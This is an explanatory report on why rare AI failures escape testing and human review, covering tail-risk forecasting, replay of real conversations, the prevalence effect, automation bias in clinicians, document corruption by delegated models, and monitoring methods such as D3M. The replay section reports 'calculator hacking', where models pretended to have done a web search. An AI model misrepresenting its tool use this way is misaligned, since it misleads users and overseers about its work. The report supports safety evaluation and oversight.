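Anthropic also had its models review the faulty code again. Opus 4.7 found the idle-session bug when it could see all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. The engineers already knew the code had a bug, so this one success doesn't show how often such a review would find an unknown one.

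### How low a failure rate can testing show?

Engineers faced the statistical limit long before language models. For civil aircraft, regulators required fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is ten billion hours. If engineers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait about 114 years on average for the first failure.

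Finding and repairing faults during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli describe a test program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, they estimate, the program would be reliable enough for the aircraft after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. They also calculate that, for an observer with no other information, a system that has run for any period without failure has a one in two chance of running for another equally long period without failure. If the dosing assistant has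 run for thirty days and nobody has found an error, that record alone gives even odds of another thirty days without one, assuming that somebody would have recognised an error.

Besides test results, engineers know how a system was designed, how earlier products from the same team performed, and how long the system has been in service. Littlewood and Strigini accept that each of these adds support, but they find that it adds less than people expect. If a development method has succeeded in all ten attempts and we know nothing else about it, the estimated chance that the next attempt fails is one in twelve. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the software, which may not match the product or the world it works in. Small improvements to a trusted design are safer than a new design, but a repair can introduce a new fault. The removal of Anthropic's December workaround is a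 later example.

AI services change too often to build up a good operating record, which takes many copies and years of use and applies only to one product in one environment. American telephone switches had such a record, reportedly meeting a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. If the hospital group updates its assistant every 30 days, each version handles 60,000 cases. Even if all of them go well and somebody would have recognised any error, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 20,000 by the 3/n rule, or one bad dose every ten days. Earlier versions add some evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two versions of a program are.

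Almost two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, which depends on the system, the claim and the budget. Faster computers had by then made very large simulated tests practical, so the remaining doubts were about the equipment that runs the tests and the "oracle", the person or program that decides whether each output is correct. They also propose treating good design practice as evidence that the software contains no dangerous fault at all, rather than evidence that it fails at some low rate. The absence of dangerous faults could be a reasonable hope for a small shutdown program, but it is much harder to argue in the case of a language model, which chooses its words partly at random.

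Standards and later work mostly accept this limit on testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, but also recognises that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is difficult. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that testing can set an upper bound on the rate of unsafe failures, but not one low enough for aircraft.

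The dosing assistant's failure rate is far above these levels, and a computer could run 15,000 test cases quickly, but checking the answers would take much longer. If a pharmacist needed three minutes per case (an invented figure), the check would take 750 hours, and the hospital group would have to repeat it after every update.

### Forecasting from the worst cases

A tester can learn more from a limited number of tests by measuring how close each one came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model's answer to the same query varies between attempts, so if a query produces a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts, a test that tries it once will almost always pass. The researchers estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it produces a particular behaviour.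 They do this by asking the query many times or, if the behaviour is a specific sentence, from the probabilities the model assigns to its words.

Jones and colleagues then look at the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches, which is roughly the highest to expect among n queries. In the data, −ln Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n increases tenfold. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums, gives a reason to expect this pattern for many distributions. They fit a straight line to the ten highest values, with −ln Q(n) and n both on logarithmic scales, and extend it to larger n.

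As an invented example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and the single worst has 1 in 1,000. The values of −ln Q are 9.21 and 6.91, a ratio of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again for each tenfold increase in queries gives 3.89 for n = 100,000. So among 100,000 queries, the operator should expect to meet one with about a 2% chance of producing the harmful answer, which is about 20 times the chance for the worst query in the test.

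The main experiments used queries that sought instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query's probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter more for safety than overestimates because they make a release look safer than it is.

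A factor of ten either way is still a wide margin for a release decision. The forecast is based on ten values, so a different sample can change it noticeably. The tests covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the sample, while popular services handle billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues also assume that queries in real use come from the same distribution as those in the test.

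The method also needs a definition of the behaviour to look for and a way to recognise it, so it suits forbidden chemistry better than a plausible but wrong dose. It measures the model's own probabilities, so it would not have found Anthropic's routing bug unless the test queries had passed through the faulty routing.

Several studies have developed the idea. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a more efficient way to estimate the risk of each query, and reliable forecasts of how bad the worst unseen query would be. Those forecasts used 30% of 7,725 queries to predict the other 70%, so they covered only about 2.3 times as many queries as they were based on. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of individual rare events directly, by steering the sampling towards them within the model's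 internal calculations. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains agents so that their worst failures are easier to forecast from a small set of tasks.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour in stages. The researchers send the model computer-generated prompts, keep those with the most extreme results, generate variations of these and repeat. If each stage keeps the most extreme tenth, three stages reach behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the model's internals. But the researchers measured only excessive length and repetition, which a program can count, and the prompts came from an artificial distribution. They warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

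### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI tests new models on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of this method that covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model wrote the next answer, and another model graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the researchers graded real traffic the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour.

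When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For those categories, the usual test predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time and replay 92%. Replay's predicted rates were also fairly close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

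Williams and colleagues fixed their replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the production figures, although they had updated their procedure after the model's release. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, which are the categories that matter most for a release decision.

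Replay's largest error was an underestimate of "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator and behaved as if it had done a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the replay system and the live one. The same weakness probably affected Anthropic's evaluations in 2025. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

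Replay can also find misbehaviour that nobody has listed in advance. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of replayed answers would have found it before that model's release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and it was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in the period they studied, so this is weak evidence that replay would find rarer failures.

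OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The dosing assistant's failure rate of 1 in 5,000 is easily high enough to measure, but the grader would need each patient's kidney values to recognise a bad dose. Replaying a single answer would probably miss a fault like the idle-session bug in Claude Code, which appeared only after an hour's pause and got worse with each later turn.

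Organisations without recent conversations of their own can forecast from public ones, though less accurately. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 when they used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with a factor of 1.75 when they used recent OpenAI data.

Agents are harder to replay, because they change files, send messages and act on other systems. OpenAI had another language model imitate the responses of these systems, using copies of the original code and records of earlier responses. A model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones did no better than chance. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simpler version at Nubank, a digital bank, which tests its customer-service agents in batches of 100 simulated conversations. Each batch takes less than ten minutes. The tests caught failed tool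 calls and a server set up without the component that interprets tool calls. But any tool that could change a customer's records returned an invented response, so the tests could not catch faults in the bank's own systems or in what an agent did to them. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate could still be as high as 3% after a batch of 100 with no failures.

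## Why do the people using the system fail to notice?

Operators often accept that testing will miss some failures, because a person checks the output before anyone relies on it. That person has to keep looking for errors that rarely occur, and trust their own judgement over an answer that looks finished. Researchers have studied both tasks, mostly in medicine and security screening, and people do worse at them than operators tend to assume.

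For example, an ambient AI scribe drafts a clinical note from the consultation, and the doctor reads the draft, corrects it and signs. Suppose a doctor signs 20 notes a day and 1 draft in 500 contains a serious error (both figures are invented). The doctor then gets a draft with a serious error about once every 25 working days.

The error might be an invention, such as a normal foot examination that never took place, or an omission. If the patient mentioned that she had stopped taking her blood thinner and the draft leaves this out, the doctor must remember the remark without a reminder on the page. After the doctor signs the note, other clinicians treat it as the record of the visit. They can't check it against the conversation because they weren't there.

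### Rare targets are easier to miss

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed people overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects on a noisy background and asked whether one of the objects was a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, people also decided much faster that an image contained none. In 2007 Wolfe and other colleagues repeated the experiment with X-ray images of luggage, and people missed 46% of the rare targets.

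Specialists also miss more when their targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal breast screening work over nine months, according to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because time pressure and other conditions also differ between the two settings.

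People miss very rare targets even more often. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports. They found only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players were searching for all the items at once, so their success depended on how often each kind appeared. By analogy, a doctor who corrects misspelt drug names every day may still miss a kind of error that appears once a month.

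Signal detection theory, the usual way to analyse such tasks, separates two possible reasons for the extra misses. People may be worse at telling targets from other things (lower sensitivity, written d′), or they may demand more evidence before they report a target (a higher criterion, c). In the simplest version of the theory,

share of targets found = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of false alarms = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

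where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a checker with a d′ of 2.5, an invented value. With a criterion of 0, the checker misses 11% of targets and raises a false alarm on 11% of the other cases. If the criterion rises to 0.75, misses go up to 31% and false alarms fall to 2%, although the checker's eyesight and knowledge are the same as before.

The evidence suggests that people miss rare targets because they use a higher criterion, meaning they require more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with rare targets and one with targets in about half the trials. People's criterion was much higher when targets were rare (by 1.8 standard deviations), while their sensitivity hardly differed. The data showed no sign that the shift was smaller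 in radiologists and security officers than in novices. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction, because fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, which may mean that some weak results were never published.

Even a careful doctor can have good reason to set a high criterion. If our doctor wanted to make as few mistakes as possible, counting a missed error and a needless query as equally bad, the best criterion would be ln(499)/2.5, or about 2.5, and the doctor would miss 89% of the serious errors. To bring the best criterion back to 0, the doctor would have to treat a missed error as about 500 times as bad as a needless query, and would then query about two correct notes every day.

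### How far do these experiments apply?

In many of the experiments, people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues found that such feedback makes the prevalence effect stronger, probably because it keeps confirming that there was nothing to find. In two tasks closer to real work, spotting road hazards and identifying immature blood cells, the shift in criterion appeared only when people received feedback. A doctor who signs a note seldom learns that day whether it was right, so the laboratory figures may overstate the problem for clinical notes. But radiologists in a screening service don't get instant feedback either, and they still missed more cancers there than in the laboratory.

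Researchers also disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that people who see few targets answer too quickly, and that many misses disappear when they can correct their last answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found in 2009 that people still frequently missed some kinds of rare target even with that option. In *No stone unturned*, participants turned virtual cubes to look for a letter T and missed more of the rare targets without searching for less time, so haste can't be the whole explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues tested 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention.

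An operator choosing a remedy needs to know why users miss errors. A doctor who signs notes too fast might benefit from a chance to reopen them, but one whose attention has drifted may miss the error again on a second look.

Unlike someone looking for a tool or a tumour, a doctor reading a draft doesn't know what the error will look like, and an omission leaves nothing on the page to see. This probably makes errors harder to find, but the experiments above don't measure this effect.

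### The more reliable the system, the weaker the check

Because of the prevalence effect, improving an AI system can make people worse at catching its remaining errors. Suppose that people check 10,000 outputs and miss errors at the rates that Wolfe and colleagues found for tools. If half of the outputs are wrong, they miss 350 of 5,000 errors. If 1% are wrong, they miss 30 of 100. The number of errors falls by a factor of 50, but the number that people miss falls by a factor of only about 12.

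In this example the better system is still much safer, but with very rare errors the gain could disappear. If Mitroff and Biggs's averages held at error rates of exactly 1% and 0.15%, people checking 10,000 items would miss 8 of 100 errors at the first rate and 11 of 15 at the second. This is not a forecast, because those averages cover many kinds of item. But a check that caught most errors in a pilot project may catch a smaller share after the system has improved.

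A catch rate measured when errors were common may not hold once they are rare, so an operator who multiplies it by the new error rate can underestimate how many errors get through. Suppose doctors reviewing an AI's drafts caught 90% of errors in a trial where 1 draft in 20 was wrong, and 1 draft in 500 is wrong now. If they still caught 90%, 1 note in 5,000 would go out with an error. If they caught only 27%, as the players did with the rarest items, about 1 note in 685 would, which is more than seven times as many.

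Even a doctor who catches an error may not realise that it is part of a pattern. One wrong sentence in 25 working days looks like a slip, so the doctor corrects it and moves on. At that rate, in a clinic where 50 doctors together sign 1,000 notes a day, the software would make two serious errors a day. If the doctors corrected every error without reporting any, patients would be safe from those errors, but the clinic would not know that its software was making them.

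### Trusting the answer on the screen

Unlike someone looking for a tool in a picture, a doctor who reads an AI system's diagnosis has been given an opinion beforehand, and may accept it even when the evidence contradicts it. This is called automation bias.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the study with the clearest figures, by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image is. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

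| Experience | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong.

A later trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training in AI prevents the problem. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with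 deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Doctors with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the drop in those three was larger than the average drop. If the flawed advice made no difference in the other three cases, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases with a planted error.

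Neither study had a group that worked without AI, so part of each gap may come from losing the AI's help rather than from harm done by its wrong advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another simulated study, of 223 healthcare professionals, which did include a baseline and found that wrong AI advice brought accuracy significantly below it. The review also says that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify. A doctor would have to listen to the consultation again to verify a clinical note fully.

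The advice in these experiments was wrong in 30% or 50% of the affected cases, far more often than in our example of 1 note in 500. We expect automation bias to be stronger when errors are rare, because people see long runs of correct output and have less reason to grow suspicious. Testing this directly at a rate of 1 in 500 would require thousands of cases, and the experiments above used between 6 and 50.

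Some evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors whose patients had used a chatbot called PreA with notes by doctors who worked without it. A classifier could tell the two sets apart only slightly better than chance, and the researchers found no significant difference in history-taking, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. They conclude that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's text. But these doctors were writing their own notes, and while comparing whole sets of notes can provide evidence against routine copying, it would not reveal one copied error among hundreds of sound notes.

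### Damage that builds up over many edits

Office workers can hand the same document to a language model many times and check it only occasionally. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces a test, DELEGATE-52, that measures what happens to the document. The test uses edits that can be exactly reversed, so it doesn't need an expert to say what each edited version should look like.

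In one task, the model splits a charity's accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a fresh session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference in content is damage. A program scores the similarity of the two versions from 0 to 100%, ignoring changes that don't affect the meaning. In a recipe, for example, it accepts 0.2 kg of butter in place of 200 g, but takes off points for 800 g. The model then does another pair of edits on the document it has just returned, and so on for ten pairs, or 20 edits.

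Laban and colleagues ran 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4) had lost or corrupted 25% of the content on average. The average over all 19 was about 50%. Python code was the exception, and 17 of the models returned it practically intact. Giving four of the models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code made their results slightly worse.

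Damage on this scale isn't rare, and a user who loses a quarter of a document will probably notice. How the damage is distributed across rounds is more relevant to hidden failures. In most rounds the models returned the document almost unchanged, and then they lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single round instead of degrading it gradually. Drops of at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the total damage. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62% of the runs had no such drop. If the risk was the same in every round, the model had about a 1 in 20 chance of making its first severe error in each round of two edits.

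A user who checks the first few edits carefully would usually find nothing wrong and might stop checking. Stronger models made small errors about as often as weaker ones, but their severe errors came later and in fewer rounds. They were also more likely to corrupt content than to delete it, and a wrong figure on a page is harder to notice than a missing page. If this trend continues, the remaining errors will be rarer and look more plausible, so they will be harder for a person to catch.

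The test can miss an error that cancels out, for instance if a model converts a ledger into euros at the wrong exchange rate and converts it back at the same wrong rate. Laban and colleagues call the corruption silent because the models introduced it without warning, but the test involved no human readers, so they did not measure how much of the corruption an accountant or a crystallographer would have spotted.

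After the paper drew public attention, the researchers published a clarification, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and says the results don't measure whether users complete their tasks or are satisfied. It puts the strongest models' loss at roughly 19 to 34%, and under 1% on average for Python. It adds that commercial products can reduce the damage with automatic verification and specialised tools. This is plausible, but the clarification doesn't measure how much they reduce it, and Microsoft sells such products.

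The scores also go out of date quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o preserved 14.7% of the content after 20 edits, while GPT-5.4, from March 2026, preserved 71.5%. Later models will probably do better, so the 25% is best read as a figure for early 2026.

### What improves the check

There is little reason to think that telling people to be careful helps, since the doctors in the Pakistani trial had just completed a course on evaluating AI output. Changing the task has had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues once tried seven changes, including having people search in pairs and forcing a delay before each answer. Only one helped people find more rare targets. It inserted short bursts of frequent targets with feedback between long stretches of rare targets without feedback, and it also caused more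 false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, planting known targets among the ordinary cases reduced misses, though mainly for targets of the same kind.

Misleading people about their performance can also reduce misses. In a simulated breast screening task in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), exaggerated feedback about how many cancers they had missed made participants too ready to report one. A hospital could hardly deceive its own doctors like this for long, so a second reading is more practical. Double reading reduced misses in an experiment by Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips, which is in Caruso and colleagues' sample, but Wolfe's pairs, who searched together, did no better than individuals.

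The best measured result on automation bias comes from the trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

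The lights can only help if the other models detect the error. Deliberate, clinically significant errors in a written case are probably easy for them to detect. If all three models missed an error that ChatGPT made, the light would stay green and give the doctor another reason to accept the wrong answer. The trial also can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the benchmark figure.

Studies conflict on whether explanations help people notice an AI system's errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors who saw the reasoning behind a suggested diagnosis were better at finding and correcting the model's errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing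 Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that biased output sharply reduced the benefit even when the model reasoned at greater length. Because a model can argue fluently for a wrong answer, more reasoning is useful mainly when the doctor can check its steps.

The way these errors arise suggests three other designs, which the trials above did not test. In the first, the doctor could enter the diagnosis and any change of medication before seeing the draft note, and a program could highlight where the draft disagrees. This would catch the omitted blood thinner if the doctor remembered it then, and it wouldn't depend on the doctor staying alert while reading. It would also use up some of the time the scribe was supposed to save.

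Another way to help users notice errors is to show the source beside each claim. If every sentence in the draft linked to the part of the conversation it came from, the invented foot examination would stand out because it had no source. Catching omissions requires a list of things the patient said that appear nowhere in the note. Both methods rely on the transcript, so if the software transcribed "fifteen" as "fifty", neither would reveal the error.

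An operator can also have reviewers focus on the riskiest items. Suppose that 50 of the clinic's 1,000 daily notes record a change of medication, and that these contain one of the day's two serious errors (these figures are also invented). A reviewer who reads only those 50 has more time for each note and encounters an error in 1 note in 50 instead of 1 in 500. Caruso and colleagues found a smaller shift in criterion when targets were less rare, so the reviewer will probably also be more willing to report an error. The method depends on knowing where errors are likely. The other serious error is in the remaining 950 notes, which doctors may read less carefully once they know that someone else is checking the risky ones.

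## What can reveal a failure that raises no alarm?

If both testing and the people who use the system can miss a failure, the operator needs other sources of evidence, such as test cases with known answers, a second measurement, expert audits, follow-up of what happened to people, complaints, or observers outside the organisation. Each source misses some failures, and each can break down without anyone noticing.

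### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test gives the running system an input whose correct output is already known. In our hypothetical example, the hospital group could invent patients, have pharmacists agree on the right dose for each, and run these cases through the dosing assistant every night. Because the test runs on the live system, it can reveal a fault introduced by yesterday's update.

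How quickly invented test patients reveal a fault depends on how the fault works. Suppose the assistant gets the dose wrong whenever a patient has weak kidneys and takes one particular drug, which is true of 1 patient in 5,000. One such test patient would reveal the fault on the first night. If the assistant instead errs at random in 1 case in 5,000, a hundred test patients a night would take 50 nights on average to reveal it. Test patients are therefore more useful if pharmacists choose them for unusual combinations of conditions and drugs than if they resemble the average caseload.

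The test also has to take the same route as real cases. A nightly test that bypassed the patient record system would miss a fault in the transfer of kidney values, just as the test in SINTEF's example missed the gas detector's blocked openings. But if an invented patient goes through the whole system, a nurse may prepare the drug, so the pharmacy software has to recognise these orders and discard them after the assistant has produced its dose.

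Known-answer tests can't reveal a fault that affects none of the test patients. They also become less useful if the real patients change while the test set stays the same, or if the provider starts adjusting the assistant to pass them.

### A second measurement

An operator can also check real cases by a different method. For the dosing assistant, this could be a small program that looks up the maximum dose of each drug for a given kidney function. It would check all 2,000 cases a day, so it could catch the first bad dose before a nurse gave it. In the QRISK2 case, comparing a few dozen hand-entered scores with the automatic ones might have exposed the error years earlier.

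The second method must not fail for the same reasons as the first. If two checks each miss 10% of faults independently, 1% of faults escape both, but slightly over 5% escape if half of each check's misses have a common cause. The small program and the dosing assistant would both read the kidney value from the patient's record, so a wrong value there would cause errors in both. A second language model that reviews the output of the first may have learned the same mistakes from similar training text.

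### Monitoring without correct answers

Many AI systems have no simple rule to check their outputs against, and the correct answers arrive late or never. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor for this situation called D3M. It uses a group of models that agree on old data. The models give the same answer where the old data determine the right one, but they tend to differ on unfamiliar cases, so unusually high disagreement is a sign that the system may be getting worse.

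Training many large models would be expensive, so D3M trains one network whose last layer holds probability distributions instead of fixed values. A random draw from that layer acts as a slightly different model, and the average over all draws is the model that doctors use. To learn what is normal, the monitor takes a random batch of old cases that were not part of the training data. For each draw it calculates

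disagreement rate = cases where the draw and the average model differ ÷ cases in the batch

The monitor records the highest rate among the draws, then repeats this with many batches. Once the system is in use, the monitor calculates the same figure for each batch of new cases and raises an alarm if the new figure is higher than all but a small share α of the old ones. Suppose the highest rate stayed below 12% in 95 of every 100 old batches. With α at 5%, a new batch whose highest rate was 19% would trigger an alarm. Even if the patients had not changed, about one batch in twenty would trigger a false alarm.

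Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version of D3M that can search through every model that fits the old data. The proofs cover systems with two possible answers, and assume that the correct answer for a given input has not changed. If a change in the patients does no harm to the model's accuracy, the chance of a false alarm is at most slightly above α, and the excess shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. If a harmful change raises the highest possible disagreement, the monitor will almost certainly detect it given enough new cases. The number needed grows in proportion to

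1 ÷ (ξ − 2ε)²

where ε is the deployed model's error rate on old data and ξ is the largest increase in disagreement that the change produces. With an error rate of 2%, a change that raises disagreement by 14 percentage points needs four times as many cases as one that raises it by 24 points. The practical version samples a limited number of draws and may include models that fit the old data poorly, so the proofs don't cover it directly.

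The researchers also tested D3M on hospital records, with a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and applied it to later half-year periods. Its accuracy hardly fell, and D3M raised few false alarms. They then deliberately created a large age shift by training a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and testing it on mixtures that included other age groups. Accuracy clearly fell, and D3M and every other method in the comparison detected the change. The hospital results are therefore stronger evidence that D3M avoids false alarms than that it is better than other methods at detecting real failures.

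D3M's results were erratic with small batches. On heart disease data from several hospitals, it detected a harmful change 38% of the time with 10 patients, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50, and these rates varied widely between runs. But on microscope images of lymph nodes, it detected a harmful change 89% of the time with only 10 images.

D3M can miss a change in the correct answers. If a new treatment lowers the risk of death for patients with the same test results, the models may all keep agreeing on the old prediction. D3M also fails when the deployed model was inaccurate from the start, because models that fit the old data equally badly may already disagree so much on those data that new data add no further disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues show that the chance of detection in that case is at most on the order of the false alarm rate.

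D3M would not help much with the dosing assistant, because that fault came from an update and D3M checks for changes in the cases. Even if the draws disagreed about every bad dose, a failure in 1 case of 5,000 would raise the disagreement rate by only 0.02 percentage points on average. D3M is better suited to a broad decline that affects many patients slightly.

### Audits, outcomes and complaints

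In an audit, an expert redoes a random sample of real cases. This can turn up errors nobody had thought of, and because the sample is random, it also gives a fair estimate of the error rate. To avoid automation bias, the expert should reach an answer before looking at the system's.

Random audits are slow to find rare failures. A pharmacist who checks 100 random cases a week would take 50 weeks on average to encounter one of the assistant's bad doses, and longer to recognise one if the pharmacist overlooks some. If someone suspects a problem with one ward or drug, a targeted audit is much quicker, but it doesn't show how common errors are overall. No audit can reveal an error if the record lacks the facts needed to recognise it.

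Checking what later happened to people can reveal errors that looked correct at the time, but how long this takes depends on the outcome being predicted. An error in predicting death within 14 days can go undetected for two weeks, while a ten-year estimate like QRISK2's takes up to ten years to check. People may also change the outcome by acting on the prediction. If a warning leads doctors to treat a patient who then survives, the warning appears to have been wrong.

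Harm from a rare failure can also go unnoticed among similar harm from other causes. Suppose, as an invented figure, that 1% of the hospital group's cases would lead to a serious drug reaction even without the assistant's errors. That makes 1,800 reactions over ninety days, and chance alone typically moves the total by about 42 in either direction, so the assistant's 36 injuries would not stand out. If all 36 were among patients with weak kidneys, who make up a tenth of the cases, they would add to about 180 reactions, a total that typically varies by 13. Somebody who looked at that group separately would probably notice the increase, but the operator has to choose the right group to look at.

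Complaints can arrive within hours and are easy to collect. They led Anthropic to its faults in 2025 and 2026, but they depend on users recognising that something is wrong. A patient who gets twice the right dose will often blame the illness. Sidhu and colleagues point out that when harm is spread thinly, providers and operators may be unable to detect it without reports from the people affected. These range from bug reports to police reports and newspaper stories.

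An operator can make it easier to find patterns in complaints by recording the case and the software version with each one. The clinic in the previous section had two serious errors a day in its AI-drafted notes. Its doctors could mark a correction as "the draft was wrong" with one click. If they did this for only a tenth of the serious errors, the clinic would receive a report every five days on average.

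### Waymo and the school buses

Sometimes an outsider has evidence that neither the provider nor its customers have. In September 2025, the Atlanta television station WXIA-TV showed a driverless Waymo taxi driving around a stopped school bus, according to Michigan Public (2025). The next month, media reports of this kind led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, to open an investigation.

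The Atlanta incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its own buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. The buses' cameras record any vehicle that passes while the stop arms are out, and they had recorded Waymo cars doing so since the first week of classes in August, about a month before the Atlanta video.

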